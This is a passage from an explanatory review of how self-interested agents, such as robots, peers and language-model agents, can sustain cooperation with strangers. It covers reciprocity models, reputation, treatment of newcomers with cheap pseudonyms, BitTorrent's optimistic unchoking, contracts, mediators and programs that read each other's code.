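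A forgiving partner removes even that penalty. Zefferman next gave 5% of the agents a rule called tit for two tats, which refuses to help only after two refusals in a row. The alternative to helping at the first meeting was now a warier rule that refuses once, helps once, and then helps until its partner refuses. An agent that refuses a forgiving partner once keeps what it would have given and loses nothing. Help at the first meeting almost disappeared, even when the agents had strong evidence that they would meet again. Zefferman also studied agents with no cue about whether they would meet again. When the alternative was to refuse once and then help, helping at the first meeting was stable in 160 of the 250 combinations he checked of benefit, relationship length and share of one-off meetings. When the forgiving and wary rules were both present, it was stable in none of them.

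Most of these agents no longer help at the first meeting, but they can still cooperate from the second onwards. For a robot about to run out of power, however, help at the first meeting may be the only help that matters. If its owner collects it and sends it elsewhere, the agent that refused has no second chance to help. Delton and colleagues' assumption that one refusal ends the relationship therefore seems closer to the truth when help prevents deactivation, and Zefferman's seems closer when help only finishes a job sooner.

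Delton and Krasnow (2014) answered Zefferman with the example of meeting a man at an airport. You lose little by being generous if you never see him again, but much more by being selfish if you do. They saw no need for Zefferman's more complex explanation, in which people learn the norms of their group. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) criticised the argument on different grounds in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*. They found that the evolved behaviour matches what an unbiased, rational agent would do, so the argument needs no built-in bias towards generosity. They also objected that agents in the model could not adjust their behaviour as they learned how long a relationship would last. For designers, this means a robot would not need a generous disposition, only a good estimate of how likely it is to meet a stranger again and how strangers respond to refusals.

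The case for reciprocity may be weaker when agents can give any amount, as they can with energy. *Super-additive cooperation*, a talk abstract, reports that repeated interaction alone does not reliably support cooperation when actions vary continuously.

### Strangers that can't recognise one another

Direct reciprocity requires an agent to recognise a former partner. Without identifiers, a cheat can refuse one agent and take help from the next, but it may still lose out later. Michihiro Kandori, in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), and Glenn Ellison, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), studied populations in which agents meet at random and can't tell one another apart. Every agent starts by helping. An agent that is refused help starts to refuse others, because it can't single out the cheat. Those agents do the same, so refusals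 spread until they reach the original cheat.

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, form two random pairs each round. If A refuses to give to B in the first round, both A and B will refuse in the second. They have a one-in-three chance of meeting each other, which leaves C and D still giving. Otherwise one of them meets C and the other meets D, and nobody gives from the third round onwards. A keeps what it would have given B, but soon no other agent will help it.

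Punishment takes longer to reach a cheater in a larger population, so agents need to expect more rounds. The table gives the lowest probability of another round at which an agent gains nothing by cheating, for c = 1 and b = 3. The values for 100 and 1,000 agents are approximate.

| Agents | Probability of another round needed | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 54% | 2.2 |
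| 100 | 83% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 89% | 9 |

With two agents, this is direct reciprocity. The requirement rises slowly as more agents join, because the number of agents refusing roughly doubles each round at first, so refusal spreads through a thousand agents in about ten rounds. Agents also have to be patient in the ordinary sense. If an owner cares only about this week's deliveries and the punishment comes next month, its robot gains by cheating.

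Agents can also be too patient for the threat of refusal to work. An agent that has just met a refusal is supposed to start refusing, but this speeds up the collapse of a system that still benefits it. With four agents and b = 5, if the chance of another round is above 90%, the agent does better to give once more before it starts refusing, so the threat is not credible. Kandori's proof avoids the problem by assuming that an agent loses enough by giving to one that refuses. Ellison instead let all the agents see the same random signal, which sometimes triggers a reset in which they all forget the past and start giving again. This makes the punishment milder, so agents are willing to carry it out.

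Errors are a serious problem without such a signal. A robot that fails to give because of a loose contact sets off the same collapse as a cheat. If 100 agents each fail by accident once in 10,000 gifts, the first failure will come after about 100 rounds on average, and roughly ten rounds later hardly anyone will be giving. If they each fail once in 100 gifts, the first failure will probably come in the first round. Ellison showed that a shared signal can keep cooperation close to its full value when errors are rare. But a single newcomer programmed to refuse everyone would set off the collapse again after every restart, so the arrangement suits a closed fleet much better than an open network.

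### Passing help on

Generalised reciprocity is a gentler rule for agents that can't recognise one another. An agent that receives help from anyone then helps somebody else, whoever that is. Help spreads through the population much as defection does in Kandori's model.

A self-interested agent still has to consider how likely the favour is to come back. Suppose an agent receives help and passes it on to another agent chosen at random, and each recipient does the same. Let h be the probability that the chain returns to the first agent before somebody breaks it. The agent loses c by passing help on and has a probability h of gaining b, after which it faces the same choice again. It therefore gains on average when h > c/b, which is the condition for direct reciprocity with h in place of w.

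The probability h that the chain returns is small in a large population. If each later agent passes help on 90% of the time, h is 50% among 10 agents, 8% among 100 and under 1% among 1,000. With c = 1 and b = 3, passing help on is worthwhile in the group of 10, but a self-interested agent in either of the larger groups does better to take the help and break the chain. Among 100 agents, passing help on would be worthwhile only if each later agent did so more than 98% of the time.

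Experiments with people fit this fairly well. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016), in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, note that in theory this kind of cooperation can't sustain itself. They ran a chained gift-giving game with large groups over a long time and, as their title indicates, the cooperation was transient. *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation* compared two groups of 40 students, one playing a direct reciprocity game and the other a generalised one. In the direct game, a student could keep 20 yen or give it to a fixed partner, who received 40. Mutual cooperation and mutual refusal both influenced players' next choices more in the direct game than in the generalised one.

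Simple agents with no memory of their partners can still sustain a moderate level of giving. In *Exploring the cooperative regimes in a model of agents without memory*, Fort simulated 1,000 agents that met in random pairs. Each agent had a probability of giving, which it adjusted after every meeting by comparing its payoff with a simple estimate of its expected payoff. For prisoner's dilemma payoffs, this rule amounts to generalised reciprocity, where an agent becomes more likely to give after a partner gives and less likely after a partner refuses. The average probability of giving settled at about one half.

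This is weaker evidence for cooperation than it looks, because nothing in the rule pulls agents towards one half. When two agents with probabilities p and q meet, the first changes by (q − p)/2 on average and the second by the opposite amount, so the population's average tends to stay where it started. That average started at one half because Fort drew the initial probabilities evenly between 0 and 1.

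Fort's *Cooperation and Self-Regulation in a Model of Agents Playing Different Games* describes a later version that does have such a pull. Its agents keep their probability of giving if they did at least as well as expected, and otherwise shift away from whatever they just did. Two agents that both refuse do badly, so both become more likely to give. An agent that gives and gets nothing becomes less likely to give again. Some prisoner's dilemma payoffs led to an average probability of giving of one half, and others led to no giving at all. The donation game is in the first group whenever b is larger than c.

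In both models, every agent follows the same fixed rule. Suppose one agent in a large population always refuses to give, while the others give half the time. With c = 1 and b = 3, the agent that refuses gets 1.5 per meeting on average, and the others get about 1. A self-interested owner would therefore reprogram its robot to refuse, and if many owners did so, giving would decline. Fort's models better explain how cooperation could persist among agents from one designer than why independent agents would keep cooperating.

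### Household agents that trade electricity slots

*Incentivising Prosocial Behaviour in Community Energy Using Multi-agent Systems* (Brooks, Powers and Borg, 2025) tests direct reciprocity on a more practical problem. It simulates 96 households that share a renewable energy source. Each household has a software agent that requests four one-hour slots a day to run appliances such as a washing machine. The system hands out slots at random, which spreads demand evenly but rarely gives households the hours they want. The agents then advertise their unwanted slots anonymously on a board and propose swaps.

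A "selfish" agent accepts a swap only if it gains a slot it wants. A "social" agent also accepts a swap that brings it no benefit, if the other agent has done it a favour and the swap doesn't take away a slot it wants. It records each favour it receives and crosses the favour off after returning it. At the end of each day, every agent compares itself with one other agent chosen at random, and may copy the other's strategy if the other got more of the slots it wanted.

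In populations with only one type of agent, favours helped social agents get more of the slots they wanted. On the first day, selfish agents got 68% of the slots they wanted and social agents got 70%. After 100 days, the social agents had built up favours and got 83%, while the selfish agents had hardly improved. The best possible allocation would have given agents 85%.

Brooks and colleagues then started with half of the agents social and half selfish. When every hour was equally popular, the social strategy took over in all 100 runs. With demand data from real British households, it took over in only 56, because many households wanted the same hours and so had less to trade. Households in the social runs got 72% of the slots they wanted, compared with 58% in the selfish runs.

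Community size made a large difference. The middle columns below use the average demand of all households. In the last column, half of the agents had the habits of pensioners living alone, and the other half had those of younger people living alone.

| Households | Runs won by social agents, out of 100 | Wanted slots received 100 days after a social win | Runs won by social agents with mixed habits |
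|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 84 | 62% | 85 |
| 48 | 87 | 69% | 94 |
| 96 | 56 | 72% | 90 |
| 144 | 11 | 73% | 80 |
| 192 | 1 | 73% | 42 |

In a small community the same agents deal with each other often, so they soon build up favours, as expected when w is high. A larger community offers more slots to choose from, but an agent is less likely to meet the one that owes it a favour. Mixed habits help because it is more likely that one household will want an hour that another doesn't. Risk pooling also worked best between partners in different circumstances.

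Social agents did worse when agents copied each other more readily. In the mixed community of 96, they won all 100 runs at the slowest copying rate Brooks and colleagues tried, but only 25 at the fastest. An agent that turned selfish could still collect the favours others owed it without doing any more itself. It is unknown how often real households would change their agent's strategy.

The study is good evidence that tracking favours can work among agents with separate interests, but it tests a mild form of generosity. A social agent never gives up a slot it wants, so it loses almost nothing by doing a favour. It also doesn't do favours for complete strangers. The first favours arise from swaps that benefit both sides, and the agents build on those, so no agent has to risk giving something away first. A robot with spare charge often can't start with such a swap, because the stranger needs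 energy now and has nothing to offer in return.

For larger communities, Brooks and colleagues suggest dividing households into clusters with complementary habits. The agents in each cluster would then meet often enough to repay favours and still have something to trade.

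## How should an agent treat a newcomer with no record?

In a large population, an agent may never again meet a stranger it has helped, so the stranger has little chance to repay it. Other agents can repay the helper instead if they know what it did. Indirect reciprocity means helping an agent because of its record towards others, or to earn a good record oneself. An agent can use records to decide how to treat most strangers, but a newcomer has no record.

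### How a record makes helping worthwhile

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave every simulated agent an image score that starts at 0, rises by 1 when the agent helps and falls by 1 when it refuses. Each agent also has a threshold, and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. An agent with a threshold of 0 therefore helps newcomers, along with any agent that has helped at least as often as it has refused.

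In one simulation, 100 agents began with random thresholds. Each took part in an average of 2.5 meetings per generation, so the same two agents rarely met twice. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1, and agents with higher payoffs had more offspring. After 166 generations, every agent had a threshold of 0.

A simpler version of the model shows why helping can be worthwhile. Suppose that a record shows only what an agent did the last time it could give, and that an agent is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient at each meeting. If it refuses, it saves c but has a bad record until its next chance to give. In a long life, it will need help once before then on average. With probability q, the agent it asks knows its record and refuses, which costs it b. Refusing therefore loses qb on average, and helping is better when

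q > c/b.

This is the condition for direct reciprocity, except that the chance of knowing a record replaces the chance of meeting again. With c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold is again one third. Agents also need enough meetings for a bad record to matter. Nowak and Sigmund give the minimum average number of meetings as (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is two if agents know every record and five if they know half.

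Records are harder to track in a larger group. When about ten randomly chosen agents saw each meeting, agents with cooperative thresholds made up a long-run share of 90% in a population of 20, 47% in a population of 50 and 18% in a population of 100.

### Asking why an agent refused

An agent's image score falls whenever it refuses to help, even if it refuses a known free rider. Other agents may then refuse to help it. An agent that helps everyone avoids this penalty. In Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, these unconditional helpers spread by chance among the more selective agents. Free riders then multiplied by exploiting them, until selective agents took over again. Cooperation lasted much longer when the researchers left unconditional helpers out.

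The economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule under which an agent loses its good standing by refusing another agent in good standing, but not by refusing one in bad standing. When A refuses B, observers therefore have to know B's record as well as what A did. Nowak and Sigmund note that this makes the rule vulnerable to errors in perception. For example, if C wrongly believes that B was in good standing, it will hold a justified refusal against A.

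Pires calls a similar problem the punishment dilemma. When agents form their own opinions and don't share them, they can't easily agree on whether a refusal to help was exploitation or punishment. In his models of people and artificial agents living together, artificial agents that helped only those with good reputations made it easier for people to tell free riders from cooperators. Artificial agents that helped everyone gave people an incentive to stop helping.

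Under either rule, an agent still has to assume something about a newcomer. Nowak and Sigmund let this assumption evolve. Each selective agent had some probability of treating an unknown recipient as good, and once selective agents made up more than c/b of the population, those with a higher probability did better. They did better because helping earned them a good record, which led other selective agents to help them later. An agent can therefore gain by helping a newcomer that never repays it, if others find out. But no agent in this model can change its name, so each is a newcomer only once.

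### When a new name costs nothing

On many networks, an agent with a bad record can drop its name and come back as a newcomer. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) calls this whitewashing.

Suppose helping a newcomer uses 1 unit of the host's resources, and a newcomer that reciprocates gives back 4. If a share h of newcomers reciprocate, the host gains 4h − 1 units per newcomer on average, so helping is worthwhile when more than a quarter of them do. With 60 honest newcomers and 40 cheats, the host gains 1.4 units per newcomer, or 140 in total. Now suppose the same 40 cheats each appear under five names. Only 60 of the 260 arrivals, or 23%, reciprocate, and a host that helps them all loses 20 units.

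The number of names each cheat uses also depends on what hosts do. If hosts help all newcomers, a cheat benefits from each new name and has reason to keep making them. With four names per cheat, 27% of arrivals return the help and hosts still gain slightly from helping everyone, but with five names per cheat they lose by it.

The table shows the host's total gain under five policies.

| Host's policy | Each cheat has one name | Each cheat has five names |
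|---|---|---|
| Help every newcomer | 140 | −20 |
| Refuse every newcomer | 0 | 0 |
| Charge an entry fee that keeps every cheat away | 180 | 180 |
| Help at the rate at which past newcomers repaid | 84 | −5 |
| Give a tenth first, and the rest after repayment | 176 | 160 |

The third row leaves out the fee and assumes that every honest newcomer can pay it, though some may not be able to. The last row assumes that cheats never repay the first tenth, though some might.

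### Helping everyone and refusing everyone

Feldman and colleagues tested several policies in a simulated file-sharing network, where computers called peers get files from one another. A peer lost 1 point when it provided a file and gained 7 when it received one. In each round, every peer made one request and was sent one by another peer. If all of them provided files, each had a net gain of 6 points per round.

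At the start, a third of the peers always provided files, a third never did, and a third compared how much another peer had given with how much it had taken. Peers could switch to a strategy that seemed to score better. Peers that never provided files changed their names after every transaction, so they always looked like newcomers.

When the selective peers helped every newcomer, cooperation failed completely. When they refused every newcomer, cooperation succeeded if all peers shared their records, because an honest peer could build a record that others could see. It failed if each peer knew only how others had treated it, because two selective peers refused each other at their first meeting, which led to more refusals. Even with shared records, refusing newcomers failed if there were no unconditional helpers at the start, because no peer would help first.

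Shared records also let cheats lie by creating fake identities and using them to praise one another. When each cheat in the simulation claimed to have received 100 services from every other cheat it met, and peers believed these reports without checking them, cooperation failed at every population size. Feldman and colleagues' remedy was to have each peer count praise only as far as it could trace that praise back through services that had actually reached it. If ten fake identities praise one another but none has ever helped an outsider, peers ignore their praise. One cheat could still earn trust by providing real services and then vouch for the others, but it would have to spend resources on those services.

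Even an accurate record can mislead if it is old. When peers kept their records indefinitely and could turn selfish without changing names, one did so after about 600 rounds and kept benefiting from its reputation. Others copied it, and cooperation eventually collapsed. Cooperation survived when peers considered only recent behaviour. An old record is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, so an agent has less reason to favour a stranger with a long history over a newcomer.

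### Making newcomers pay

Taking a new name is less attractive if an agent must give up some payoff to enter. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models agents who meet in random pairs and play the donation game with c = 1 and b = 2, both choosing at the same time. In every period, some agents leave and the same number arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

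If names are permanent, agents can cooperate fully by refusing any agent that broke the rules in the previous period. If agents can change names freely, a cheat can gain 1, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. If all the agents threatened to stop giving as soon as anyone cheated, the arrangement would be as vulnerable to mistakes as it was in Kandori's model.

Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer gives to an established agent, which sometimes gives nothing back. Two established agents give to each other, as do two newcomers. In each period, a random signal visible to all agents determines whether established agents collect dues.

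The dues have to cancel the gain from cheating. Suppose that a tenth of a large population leaves each period, and that established agents refuse newcomers with probability d. An established agent that cheats gains 1 and has a 90% chance of staying long enough to take a new name next period. Under that name, it has a 90% chance of meeting an established agent, whose refusal would leave it with −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. It also gives up a 10% chance of meeting a newcomer and collecting dues worth 1. Its expected loss from taking a new name is therefore (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1)d, or 1.9d. Cheating brings no net gain when 0.9 × 1.9d is at least 1, so established agents have to refuse newcomers about 58% of the time.

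Each of these refusals lowers the pair's total gain from 2 to 1. Over a lifetime averaging ten periods, an agent gains about 9.5 instead of 10, a loss of roughly 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do much better in a large population where agents can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes. Established agents must always gain more by keeping their names than by starting again under new ones, and the least wasteful way to ensure this is to take something from newcomers and give it to established agents.

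Sellers on eBay, for example, might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. People who traded cards from the game *Magic* online expected a trader with no reputation to send a card first.

The loss is small in the model because newcomers can get through a bad first period. A robot that is about to run out of power can't give charge or wait until the next meeting, so requiring dues would exclude the newcomers that need help most.

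A fee in money has a similar drawback. Friedman and Resnick consider agents that each expect to gain 10 over their lifetimes. A unit of money matters only a hundredth as much to the rich agents as to the poor ones. A fee must be more than 100 to stop a rich agent from cheating for a gain of 1, and no poor agent would pay that much to gain 10. Paying the fees back to participants would help those who stay long enough to recover theirs, but not those who know they will leave soon.

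Instead of making names expensive, Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary issue each participant only one identifier for a particular community. A blind signature, a cryptographic method, lets the intermediary certify the identifier without seeing it, much as someone could sign a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper and leave a signature on the letter inside. Agents can then refuse anyone without a certified identifier and treat newcomers who have one well, because those newcomers can't later shed a bad record by changing names.

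This could work for robots if a registry gave each machine one credential, like those in Singh and Pandey's energy market. It is harder for software agents because an owner can start a thousand copies of one in minutes. A registry would have to limit the number of identifiers per owner, and somebody would have to check who the owners are.

### Learning from earlier newcomers

A host that can't limit the supply of new names can base its treatment of newcomers on how recent newcomers have behaved. Under the adaptive policy that Feldman and colleagues recommend, each peer keeps a running ratio of the services newcomers have provided to those they have taken, and helps the next newcomer with a probability equal to that ratio. The ratio reflects only about the last ten services, so it changes quickly. If newcomers have recently provided six services for every ten they took, the next one has a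 60% chance of getting help.

With shared records, this policy did as well as refusing every newcomer until turnover became very high, with about 10% of peers leaving after each transaction. With private records it did much better, because it allowed the first gifts that get cooperation started. Whitewashing nearly disappeared. Newcomers that took without giving lowered the ratio, so a new name became less useful as more cheats used one.

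In the worked example, the adaptive policy gains 84 instead of 140 when names are fixed, because the host turns away 40 of every 100 newcomers although helping them would bring a net gain on average. When cheats use five names, the policy loses 5 instead of 20. A host that helped everyone when more than a quarter repaid, and nobody otherwise, would do better in both cases. But if it learned about newcomers only by helping them, it couldn't discover that they had become more honest after it stopped. The adaptive policy has the same problem if its ratio falls to zero, so a host should keep helping a few newcomers as a test.

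The policy is also somewhat unfair, because an honest newcomer that arrives after a run of cheats is likely to get nothing.

### Starting with a small gift

A host can also limit its loss by giving a little first and more once the newcomer repays. If the first gift is a tenth of the full amount, the host loses 20 in total to 200 false names, while the 60 honest newcomers still bring in 180.

A more careful cheat would repay the first gift and keep the second. The host would gain 0.3 and lose 0.9, for a net loss of 0.6 per name. If this happened with all 200 names, the host would still have a net gain of 60. The cheat would also have to make a repayment under each new name, which makes new names less attractive.

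The example assumes that agents lose nothing by going slowly. Friedman and Resnick discuss other economists' models, in which partners start with low stakes and gradually trust each other more. They conclude that in their own setting, a slow start would waste more than dues would. While the stakes are low, both sides miss out on the gains from larger exchanges, whereas the established agent at least receives a newcomer's dues.

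Lending in small amounts works better for some resources than others. A host can easily lend a second of computing time or a fragment of a file. But a robot that needs 5 units of charge to reach a charger can't get there with half a unit, and it can't repay the first instalment before it needs the second.

### One slot for a newcomer

BitTorrent, a widely used file-sharing system, limits the amount of help instead of judging which newcomers deserve it. It cuts a file into pieces, which downloaders pass to one another. Cohen (2003) explains in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* that each peer sends data to a fixed number of others, four by default. It reviews this choice every ten seconds and favours the peers that have recently sent it data fastest.

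If peers sent data only to those that sent data back, a new peer could never begin, because it has no pieces to send. Each peer therefore also makes one "optimistic unchoke", sending data to one other peer regardless of what that peer has sent back, and picks a different one every 30 seconds. Cohen says 30 seconds is long enough for the recipient to start returning data at full speed, and compares the practice to cooperating on the first move of a prisoner's dilemma. *Bittyrant*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, lists two purposes for optimistic unchoking, getting new peers started and looking for better sources of data.

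This amounts to hospitality on a fixed budget, because each host gives away only one slot at a time, however many false names a cheat creates. The false names may still crowd out honest newcomers. The gift also helps the newcomer give something back, because once it has a complete piece, it can copy that piece to others without losing it. To speed this up, a BitTorrent peer chooses its first piece at random instead of choosing the rarest one, which would probably take longer to arrive. A robot can't reciprocate a gift of battery charge in this way, because it loses any charge it passes on.

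BitTorrent was very successful even though it doesn't stop all exploitation. *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* reports that its incentives aren't robust against strategic users, and that every peer contributes some resources that don't directly improve its own performance. *BitTorrent is an Auction* disputes that BitTorrent works like tit for tat and argues that peers in effect bid for one another's upload capacity. On either account, a selfish peer can take more than it returns. BitTorrent's success suggests that a system can tolerate some exploitation when giving uses few resources, though users might well have been less tolerant if each upload had used many more.

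### Language-model agents that judge one another

The policies so far use simple counts. A language-model agent can also talk to a stranger, remember what the stranger did and form an opinion of it, but this takes time and the opinion may be wrong. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) looks at how this affects which agents survive.

The study simulated a hunter-gatherer society of agents run by GPT-5-mini. The agents could collect plants, hunt, share health points, talk, reproduce, rob and fight. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. "Universal" agents cared about everyone, "reciprocal" agents cared about those who cared about others in the same way, "kin-focused" agents cared about their family, and "selfish" agents cared about themselves. The prompts assigned these types and children inherited them, so the experiment tests which type lasts, not which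 one a model would choose.

The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food plentiful, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Food scarce | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
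| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reciprocal agents do best when types are visible and agents have plenty of opportunity to talk, while universal agents do best when judging others takes a lot of effort. The table supports this only in part. Types were also visible in the first setting, but kin-focused agents survived most often there, partly because universal agents helped them while they saved their own surplus for their children. Reciprocal agents did do best when food was scarce, because they shared with cooperative agents and excluded free riders. Having less time to talk should make judging harder, yet in the runs with less time, reciprocal agents survived in three and universal agents in two.

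The best evidence for universal helping comes from the setting with hidden types. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents didn't need to judge anyone, and others could hardly misread their behaviour, so they quickly gained a good reputation. They survived in all four runs, but with so few runs, a lead of four to two could easily be luck.

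The simulation also favours helping all newcomers in ways that many networks don't. Its agents could not return under a new name, and the group was so small that selfish agents soon revealed themselves by attacking others. In Feldman and colleagues' network, where cheats changed names after every transaction, helping all newcomers failed completely.

In an older experiment, *Cooperate or Collapse* tested what happens when a group can't turn a harmful newcomer away. It used a simulation platform called GovSim, whose three settings were a fishing village, a pasture and a river that factories polluted. In each, agents shared a stock of up to 100 units, which doubled every month but collapsed if it fell below 5. In the fishing village, four agents run by GPT-4o, the best performer of the models tested in 2024, had three months to settle on a sustainable level of use. A profit-seeking newcomer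 that had seen none of this then joined and reduced the total gain.

The stock lasted the full twelve months in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 in the ordinary version without the newcomer. A measure of how equally the agents shared the gains fell from 94% to 72%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large amount in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it. The others could only talk to the newcomer, not refuse it or cap its share. A cap like BitTorrent's single slot might have protected the stock while they found out what the newcomer was like, but the experiment didn't include one. Newer models may handle such an arrival differently.

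### When screening is worth its cost

The case for open help is strongest when names are hard to change. A host that helps newcomers can then earn a good record, it avoids misjudging honest agents, and a newcomer can cheat it only once before others know. The case for screening rests mainly on agents being able to change names easily, and on the finding in both Nowak and Sigmund's model and Pires's that unconditional helpers benefit free riders.

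Testing newcomers can become worthwhile when each cheat uses more names. Suppose the host in the worked example can test each newcomer, and each test reduces its gain by 0.2. The test catches 90% of cheats but also wrongly rejects 10% of honest newcomers. If each cheat has one name, the host helps 54 honest newcomers and 4 cheats and gains 138 after accounting for the tests, slightly less than the 140 it would gain by helping everyone. If each cheat has five names, the host helps 54 honest newcomers and 20 false names and gains 90, whereas it would lose 20 without the test.

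A host should find out how easily a stranger could have got its name before deciding how closely to check the stranger. If names are hard to get, the host can help first and rely on the prospect of a bad record to deter cheating. If they are easy to get, the host can limit its losses without refusing every newcomer by setting aside a limited budget for them and adjusting it according to how earlier ones behaved.

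The host's calculation leaves out the six honest newcomers that the test wrongly rejects. The host loses 3 units of future gain for each one. If a rejected newcomer was about to run out of power, its owner may lose the whole job, and the host has no reason to count that loss. A self-interested host will therefore tend to screen more strictly than is best for the host and honest newcomers together.

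## What can binding agreements and readable code add?

A host that screens newcomers still has to guess what each one will do. It can avoid guessing if it and the newcomer first make an agreement that changes what each gains by refusing. This can work even if the two have never met and won't meet again, as long as something makes the agreement binding.

### Contracts

A contract is a set of payments that depend on what each agent does. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both give and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent that refuses pays the other 2.

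An agent that gives to a refuser now gets 0 + 2 = 2, and the refuser keeps 3 − 2 = 1. If both refuse, the payments cancel and each gets 1. An agent therefore gets 2 by giving and 1 by refusing, whatever the other does. Any payment larger than the cost c makes giving the better choice, because refusing saves only c.

Signing is also safe if the contract takes effect only when both agents sign. If the other agent doesn't sign, nothing changes, and if it does, both get 2 instead of 1. The joint signature matters because, as *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes, earlier work by economists shows that payments each agent promises on its own don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

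A contract can help even when only one robot has anything to give now. If the idle robot loses 1 by sharing charge and the other gains 2, any price between 1 and 2 leaves both better off, provided the robot in need can pay later. Every arrangement that binds both sides is trade rather than hospitality, as with Singh and Pandey's energy sales.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that chooses for any agent that delegates to it, following a rule it announces beforehand. Suppose the mediator gives on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and refuses on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table shows what the first agent gets.

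| First agent | Second agent delegates | Second agent gives on its own | Second agent refuses on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| gives on its own | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| refuses on its own | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than refusing, and it is better by 1 if the other agent delegates too. Neither agent has to compensate the other, but each has to let the mediator choose its action. A mediator can't help when only one robot has something to give, because that robot would lose 1 by delegating to any mediator that gave its charge away.

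In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two agents learned the game by trial and error. Without a mediator, both learned to refuse. When they could delegate to a mediator, they almost always did. The mediator was also learning, and came to give only when both agents had delegated.

Cooperation is harder to secure in larger groups. Suppose three agents each hold 1 unit that they can put into a pool, which doubles its contents and divides them equally among all three. If all three contribute, each gets 2. If a mediator contributes for any two that delegate, the third can stay out, keep its own unit and collect a share, for a total of 2.33. A mediator that contributes only when all three delegate removes this temptation, but then a single refusal prevents any contribution. The mediator can instead contribute for two agents only some of the time. If it does so at most three quarters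 of the time, the third agent gains nothing on average by staying out. Contributing less often than that lowers what the other two get.

### Programs that read each other's code

A program can read another program's code before it acts, an option people lack. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each submit a program that decides whether to open their disk space to public use. One possible program compares its own text with the other program's and opens the disk space only if the two are identical.

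If both programmers submit it, both agents give and get 2. A programmer who submits anything else is refused and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. An agent that cheats loses help in the same meeting, rather than later as in a repeated game, because the other program checks before it acts. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) mentions the Ethereum blockchain as a practical setting, where programs called smart contracts can inspect one another.

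However, the rule is a poor fit for strangers because it requires identical text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an agent written in C++ and one written in Python would refuse each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes the same problem with two slightly different versions from different communities. Robots from different makers would presumably fail the test nearly every time.

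### Tolerating differences in code

A more tolerant program checks what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will give to it. It gives if it finds one and refuses otherwise. Since the proof system proves only true statements, no program can take from DupocBot without giving.

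Two copies of DupocBot give to each other, though this is less obvious because each gives only if it can prove that the other gives. The result follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which says that when a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs give". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and give, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the code, so by the theorem it can prove that both give. Each program then finds a proof and gives. This also holds for searches of limited length, as long as the limit is high enough.

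Two sensible-looking programs can still fail to cooperate. CupodBot gives unless it can prove that the other program will refuse, and DupocBot refuses unless it can prove that the other program will give. Swapping "give" and "refuse" throughout one program's code produces the other program, and the same swap turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. Duclaux and colleagues show that the two must therefore act in opposite ways when they meet. DupocBot never gives to a program that refuses it, so DupocBot refuses, and CupodBot gives and gets nothing.

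Proof searches of this sort are also impractical. Duclaux and colleagues proved for themselves what each pair of programs would do, because running the searches would have taken too much computation. Simulation is simpler. A program can give outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy what it does. If the other program works the same way, the simulation may contain another simulation, but each has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 steps on average. With three or more agents, the simulations multiply because each agent has to simulate all the others. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead has language models read the other agent's code and infer what it means. This works with any programming language, but a model can misread code, so the agent loses the guarantee that a proof provides.

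Readable code doesn't settle which agreement the agents reach. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each agent at least what it could secure against hostile opponents, which is 1 in this game. That includes lopsided deals. If both programs contain the rule that A always gives and B gives 60% of the time, A averages 1.2 and B averages 2.4. A has no reason to leave, since it would then get 1, but its owner would have preferred equal terms. Strangers have to settle on a rule before they meet, and their owners may want different ones.

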